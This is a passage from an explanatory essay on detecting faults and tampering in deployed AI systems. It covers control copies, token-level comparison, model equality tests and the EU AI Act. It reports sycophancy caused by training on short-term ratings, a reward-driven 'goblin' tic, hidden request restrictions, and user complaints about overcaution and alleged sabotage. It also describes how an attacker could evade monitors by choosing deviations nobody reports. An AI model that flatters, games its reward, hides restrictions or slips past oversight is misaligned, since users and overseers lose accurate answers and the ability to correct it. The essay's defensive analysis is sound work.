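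In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI also blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being encouraged to quit their job today and regret it next month, but the rating records only today's reaction. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when the ratings are good.

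An attacker could benefit from the same weakness. If a shopping assistant flatters its customers while steering them towards one brand, they may well rate it above an honest assistant.

### New causes in 2026

Users complained again in spring 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to the program around the model. One cause was a deliberate change, announced to users, that made the model reason less by default before answering in order to reduce long waits. Another was a bug in how Claude Code deleted old reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made earlier choices.

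Human and automated code reviews had missed this bug, as had several kinds of tests. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Even when they tried the public version, an unrelated change in how it displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change with all the related code available. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

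The remaining cause was a short added instruction telling Claude to keep its answers brief. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing the instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 3,500 test tasks at the error rates used above.

A habit in OpenAI's models lasted much longer. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, an increase that did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI was checking the model for verbal tics because users had found it overfamiliar, and it counted "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses and asked for the word to be included.

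OpenAI found the cause months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned them about 78 times as often as other answers did. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality. The company thinks later training on text the models had written reinforced the habit.

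This resembles the case of the assistant that recommends one watch slightly too often. Each use of "goblin" is harmless, and only the frequency is odd. But "goblin" is a rare and funny word that people remember, whereas the name of a popular watch would not stand out.

### Complaints as an alarm

User feedback helped to expose all of these faults. Users are good at noticing some changes that overall scores don't show, because they know what they asked for and can compare the answer with earlier ones.

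The number of complaints is a much cruder signal. If a million people use an assistant each day and one in a thousand normally complains, the developer receives 1,000 complaints a day, give or take about 30 by chance. A fault that affects 8,000 people and prompts 1% of them to complain adds 80. In a quiet month the developer might notice within days, but a new release or a popular post about declining quality could easily change the total by hundreds. A fault that affects 160,000 people would add 1,600 complaints, which would be hard to overlook.

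Complaints can also increase without any single fault to explain them. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was getting worse, although staff saw no sign of a problem in their own use or in the main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the week-long investigation that followed, in which engineers sorted more than 100 reports a day. They found several small problems, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model change language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline may also have come from changes in how people used Codex. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions had become so long that the model had to work from a summary of the earlier part.

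The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* mentions a dispute from the second half of 2023, when users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" and the company denied any significant change. A developer that regularly hears such accusations has some excuse for responding slowly.

### Whether an attack would last longer

An accidental fault can have obvious symptoms, such as Thai words in an English answer. An attacker can test a change beforehand and drop any version that people would report. They can also choose a target that nobody complains about, such as a recommendation that leaves the customer reasonably satisfied. Deliberate deviations could therefore last longer than these accidents, most of which lasted between a few days and a month.

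In June 2026, for the first two days after releasing its model Fable 5, Anthropic secretly restricted some requests about building advanced language models, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Unlike the company's usual safeguards, these restrictions gave users no warning. Anthropic estimated that they affected fewer than one organisation in a thousand and about 0.03% of traffic, less than a twentieth of the share that Claude's misrouting affected at first. The company ended the restrictions on 10 June and later called them a mistake. Because they ended so soon, nobody can tell how long they would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

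Once users know about one hidden restriction, they have more reason to suspect others. In November 2026, Anthropic had to deny that it had trained Claude to sabotage people's work (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). The company attributed some of the complaints to overcaution, which it had also seen in models without the latest training changes.

An outside attacker lacks the access that Anthropic's staff had, and trying to get it is risky. Every accident described here began with a change that employees made openly, so investigators could review recent changes and undo the suspicious ones. Anthropic reversed the token-selection change for Sonnet 4 even though it never reproduced the fault in that model. An attacker's change may be harder to find because it may be missing from the company's records, but an unexplained entry in those records could expose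 the whole attack.

Investigations into accidental faults can also expose an attack. While looking for the cause of the Codex complaints, engineers compared the exact tokens that versions of their software from several months had sent to the model. They found two extra newline characters, which did not affect the model's performance. The same search would probably have exposed an instruction that an attacker had secretly added to those requests.

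The typical accident may last longer than these examples suggest, because somebody eventually noticed all of them.

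## Checking a deployed system against a control copy

Complaints are a slow way to detect an attack, and an attacker would choose errors that nobody complains about. Taddeo and colleagues proposed an automatic alarm in 2019. The owner keeps a second copy of the system in controlled conditions, constantly compares the two, and investigates when they diverge.

They were writing about AI that defends computer networks. They distinguished trusting such a system, which means handing it a task and no longer watching it, from relying on it while still watching and able to step in. They argued that owners should not trust AI with this work, because good past behaviour is no evidence against a dormant backdoor.

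Taddeo and colleagues recommend the control copy alongside other measures. Suppliers should build their models in house, on data they have collected and checked themselves, and use adversarial training, in which one AI system attacks another so that the second learns to resist. Once the system is in use, they should run the control copy continuously, regularly stage mock attacks on it to establish how it normally behaves, and set an alert threshold that suits the risk. Taddeo and colleagues concede that these measures may cost too much for an ordinary business. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), Taddeo urges policymakers to adopt them for national security and defence.

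### Whether the threshold can be zero

With a 0% threshold, any difference between the two copies raises an alert. Taddeo and colleagues accept that this could make monitoring unworkable, and that too high a threshold would make the system unreliable. But they expect small differences to be infrequent, and less likely to be false alarms, in a system that a supplier has built in house and trained adversarially. They conclude that a 0% threshold may be practical for such systems.

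This reasoning is incomplete because in-house development and adversarial training should make attacks rarer but don't prevent harmless differences, which come from random choices and rounding. If attacks become rarer and harmless differences don't, a larger share of the alerts will be false.

The claim is more reasonable for an image classifier, which picks the label with the highest score. Rounding changes that label only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. Two identical copies of a language model will normally answer the same question differently, because each draws its tokens at random. The owner can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Identical copies should then give identical answers, but in practice their answers often still differ.

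### Why identical copies disagree

In September 2025, researchers asked a Qwen model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

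The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs would match exactly less than 8% of the time. With a 0% threshold, an owner who compared this system with a perfect copy would get an alert for more than 92% of such answers.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230 and then adds another 4, it rounds the result back to 1,230 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

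A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

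The number and type of processors can also change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because a tiny early difference can change the rest of the chain. A control copy would therefore need the same hardware as the deployed system.

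vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, now offer repeatable modes, but these are slow. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual delay per token. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%.

The modes also don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four versions on two models. Three versions gave identical results in every test with Llama 3.1, but all four showed differences in every type of test with Gemma 3. The team compared the models' raw scores down to the last bit, and differences that small often don't change the chosen token.

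Qin and colleagues built better software that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, and Xin and colleagues cut the extra delay to between 4% and 17%. These are the developers' own measurements. If they hold up, a 0% threshold is now technically possible for a language model, provided both copies run the same software on the same hardware and receive exactly the same text. For an assistant that searches the web, the owner would have to record every page it reads and give the copy the recorded version.

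### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose an owner makes a million comparisons a day, the copies disagree harmlessly on 0.1% of them, and an attacker alters ten answers. The owner gets 1,000 false alerts and ten real ones, so about 1% of the alerts are real. Ten extra alerts are too few to notice in the daily total, which varies by about 32 by chance.

Standard software does much worse than 0.1%. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

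| Harmless disagreements | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

If a person needs five minutes to check an alert, 1,000 alerts take 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. A computer could screen the alerts first by putting the same question to the copy repeatedly under different loads, and dismissing the alert if the copy ever gives the deployed system's answer. "New York City" came up eight times in 1,000, so the computer would need about 290 repeats for a 90% chance of seeing it. For 1,000 alerts that is 290,000 repeats, less than a third of the system's normal daily work.

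An attacker could get past this check by using only answers that the honest system sometimes gives. That restriction would rule out most dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose, but the attacker could still make the system favor one of two equally good watches.

### Comparing answers one token at a time

Comparing whole answers exaggerates harmless differences, because one changed token can alter all the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running a trusted copy on the deployed system's answer. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have produced after the same text. A rounding difference that changes one token then counts only once, and the comparison continues from the answer the user received.

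The method also works with randomness switched on, as long as both systems use the same seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers. The software gives each token i a score ℓᵢ, adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the deployed system chose token a and the copy would have chosen token b, the gap between them is

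(ℓ_b + T·g_b) − (ℓ_a + T·g_a).

Rounding usually produces a small gap between the deployed system's outputs and the control copy's, while a changed model tends to produce larger or more frequent gaps.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The team set the alert threshold from honest runs and then made deliberate changes to the system. Detecting weights rounded to 4 bits, a way to save money, took about 300 tokens, and detecting subtler changes typically took between 1,000 and 5,000. The threshold had to be looser when the honest runs came from different types of processor, and the method then failed to reliably detect the two smallest changes to one of the models. Combining the gaps in other ways that gave more weight to rare large ones restored much of the method's power to detect changes.

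A shared seed also makes a slight bias much easier to detect. In the earlier example, an auditor needed about 5,300 answers to detect that an assistant recommended one watch 53% of the time instead of 50%. With the same random numbers, the assistant and its copy would pick the same watch in about 97 of every 100 answers, and in the other three only the assistant would pick the favoured watch. If rounding changes the choice only once in 1,000 answers, about 180 answers give the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection. The auditor compares the assistant with the copy, so they don't need to know what share would be fair.

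Checking an answer is also faster than generating one, because a model can process a finished answer all at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. But the auditor needs the model's weights and the sampling seed.

### Testing a rented model

Many companies rent a model from a provider and control neither the server nor the seed. If the model's weights are public, they can still compare the service with a copy of their own. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this, which works in four steps:

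1. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy.
2. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It adds the average similarity between two reference answers to the average similarity between two answers from the service, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference answer and one from the service.
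4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

Suppose each answer is the name of one of two watches, and the reference copy names the first watch half the time. Two of its answers match 50% of the time. If the service names the first watch 80% of the time, two of its answers match 68% of the time, and one answer from each source matches 50% of the time. Adding the match rates within each source and subtracting twice the rate between them gives 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the service names the first watch 53% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.0018. This bias is a tenth as large as the first, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many answers.

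The team tried the test on five models after rounding their weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected the typical change 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected changes much less often when the weights were rounded only from 32 bits to 16.

In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. No single audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. Providers often round weights to save money, so such a difference is not evidence of an attack. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share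 the results with the company before publication.

Other studies have had less success with the method. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test usually detected rounded weights in smaller models only about 5% of the time. Honest services running the same model also differed noticeably from one another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found rounding harder to detect in a smaller model. A simple text classifier, applied to Gao and colleagues' data, recognised rounded versions of a model with 70 billion parameters almost perfectly but did no better than chance on one with 8 billion.

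Rare deviations are even harder to detect, because a sample of 250 answers will seldom contain one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) likewise says that text alone can't expose a provider that runs a cheaper model for only a small share of requests.

A customer who rents a closed model has no reference copy. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that such a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, and even that baseline changes over time. OpenAI used to attach a code to each answer that identified the setup behind it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. The name with the fewest different codes returned 37, even though it supposedly referred to one fixed version, and the name with the most returned 223. A new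 code doesn't necessarily mean that the answers changed, since OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers. But when a customer does notice a change in the answers, there are many possible innocent explanations.

### What the copy shares with the original

If both systems receive the same inputs, a control copy can expose almost anything done to the deployed system alone, including edited weights, a secretly added instruction or a request sent to the wrong server. It can also catch a backdoor planted after the copy was made, but only when an input contains the trigger, because only then will the deployed system's answer differ from the clean copy's. A correctly configured copy would probably have exposed Anthropic's misrouted requests much sooner than complaints did.

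A control copy can't expose an error it shares with the deployed system, whether the error comes from training data poisoned before the copying, from false inputs such as altered weather data, or from malware that spreads to both machines, as fast16 could.

None of the attacks that Taddeo and colleagues describe would make the copies diverge. The poisoned dosage model and the classifier trained on doctored stop signs would have the same faults in both copies. The turtle and the eyeglasses would fool both copies, since both would process the same picture with the same weights. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that in-house development is meant to prevent poisoning and adversarial training is meant to resist altered inputs. In that case, those measures address the attacks in their examples, and the control copy covers a different danger.

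They may also have meant that the copy should not receive live inputs, since they want to keep it in controlled conditions. A copy of a poisoned model would still be poisoned. An attack through altered inputs might change the deployed system's behaviour and not the copy's, but because the two would not share inputs, the owner could compare only averages and totals, and two extra misidentifications a day would go unnoticed among the usual hundred.

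Updates are another weak point. The owner has to install every legitimate update on both systems or they will disagree, so a malicious change hidden in an update reaches both. A system that keeps learning from its users has the same problem. If the copy learns from the same users, an attacker can mislead both, and if it doesn't, the two will gradually diverge for harmless reasons.

### What other checks would add

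An owner can combine the copy with checks that don't share its weaknesses.

| Check | Main cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control copy | Extra computing, slower software | Tampering after the copying | Earlier poisoning, false inputs, tampering with both copies |
| System of different origin | A second system, many honest disagreements | Poisoning or tampering that affects only one system | Errors both learned from the same source |
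| Test inputs with known answers | Writing and replacing secret questions | Lasting changes on the topics tested | Rare triggers, untested topics |
| Later audits of outcomes | Record-keeping and delay | Any deviation with measurable consequences | A few cases among many, harm before the audit |
| Control of data and weights | Staff time, slower updates | Altered files, unapproved data | Crafted inputs, errors in approved data |

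A control system of different origin works best when there are few decisions and each one matters. Two face-recognition systems as accurate as those Sharif and colleagues attacked in 2016 would disagree on at most about 6% of ordinary images. At 4,000 identifications a day, that is at most roughly 230 disagreements, and a guard could look at each one. Eyeglasses designed to fool one system would not necessarily fool the other, though such attacks sometimes carry over. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, the same approach would produce too many disagreements to review, and somebody would have to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

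Test questions stop working once an attacker can recognise them, because he can then make the system answer them correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend hiding the questions among ordinary requests and sending them from varied accounts and places. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses everyday questions with one-word answers and identifies a model by how often it gives each answer. A provider could fake the result only by imitating the whole model. The method can show that somebody has swapped the model, but it won't detect a false claim about vaccines unless one of the questions is about vaccines.

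Audits of outcomes compare a system's outputs with what later happened, such as what the weather was, whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, or whether a patient's blood clotted too slowly or too fast. They need no theory about how the attack worked, so they can catch poisoning and false inputs, which a control copy misses. But many outcomes are not systematically recorded, such as whether a person who asked a chatbot about vaccines later got vaccinated.

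The easiest first step is to check a hash of the weights, but this doesn't cover the instructions, software and servers around the model, where a control copy is most useful. Training a leading language model in-house is much more expensive than it was in 2019, so few companies could now do it. Most have to rely on an outside supplier, whose own staff might be the attackers.

A supplier could prove that it ran the right model by using special hardware to sign each answer together with a record of the exact setup that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would expose any change to the setup, but say that the infrastructure for doing it on a commercial scale does not exist. A mathematical proof doesn't require special hardware, and *NanoZK* (2026) describes one that would fail if the supplier used weights other than those it had committed to. Such proofs have been slow. Karvonen and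 colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

Faster proofs may leave room for a small deviation. The proof in *FlashProve-Next* certifies that the share of tokens breaking the agreed rules is below a public threshold, so an attacker who needs fewer rule-breaking tokens than the threshold permits could still pass. A proof that the supplier ran the agreed weights also does not show that those weights were free of poisoning.

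### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but the Act does not require a control copy. Article 15 also sets no alert threshold and no smallest deviation that a provider must be able to detect. Article 72 separately requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale.

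These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Much of the AI that Taddeo and colleagues had in mind may fall outside Article 15. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where they thought control copies most necessary. Under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity also do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

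The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing them were a main reason for the postponement. Existing documents are general. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international report on the robustness of neural networks, was still in preparation when Taddeo and colleagues wrote. Published in 2021, it describes ways to test a network but sets no pass mark. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closer to what Taddeo and colleagues proposed. It tells operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time and names data poisoning as a possible cause, but leaves them to decide how large a change should raise an alert.

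Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the AI Act treats an audit as valid until the provider declares a change to the system. To check independently whether the system has changed, an auditor could keep a control copy of the version they examined, but only if the provider is willing to hand over the weights.
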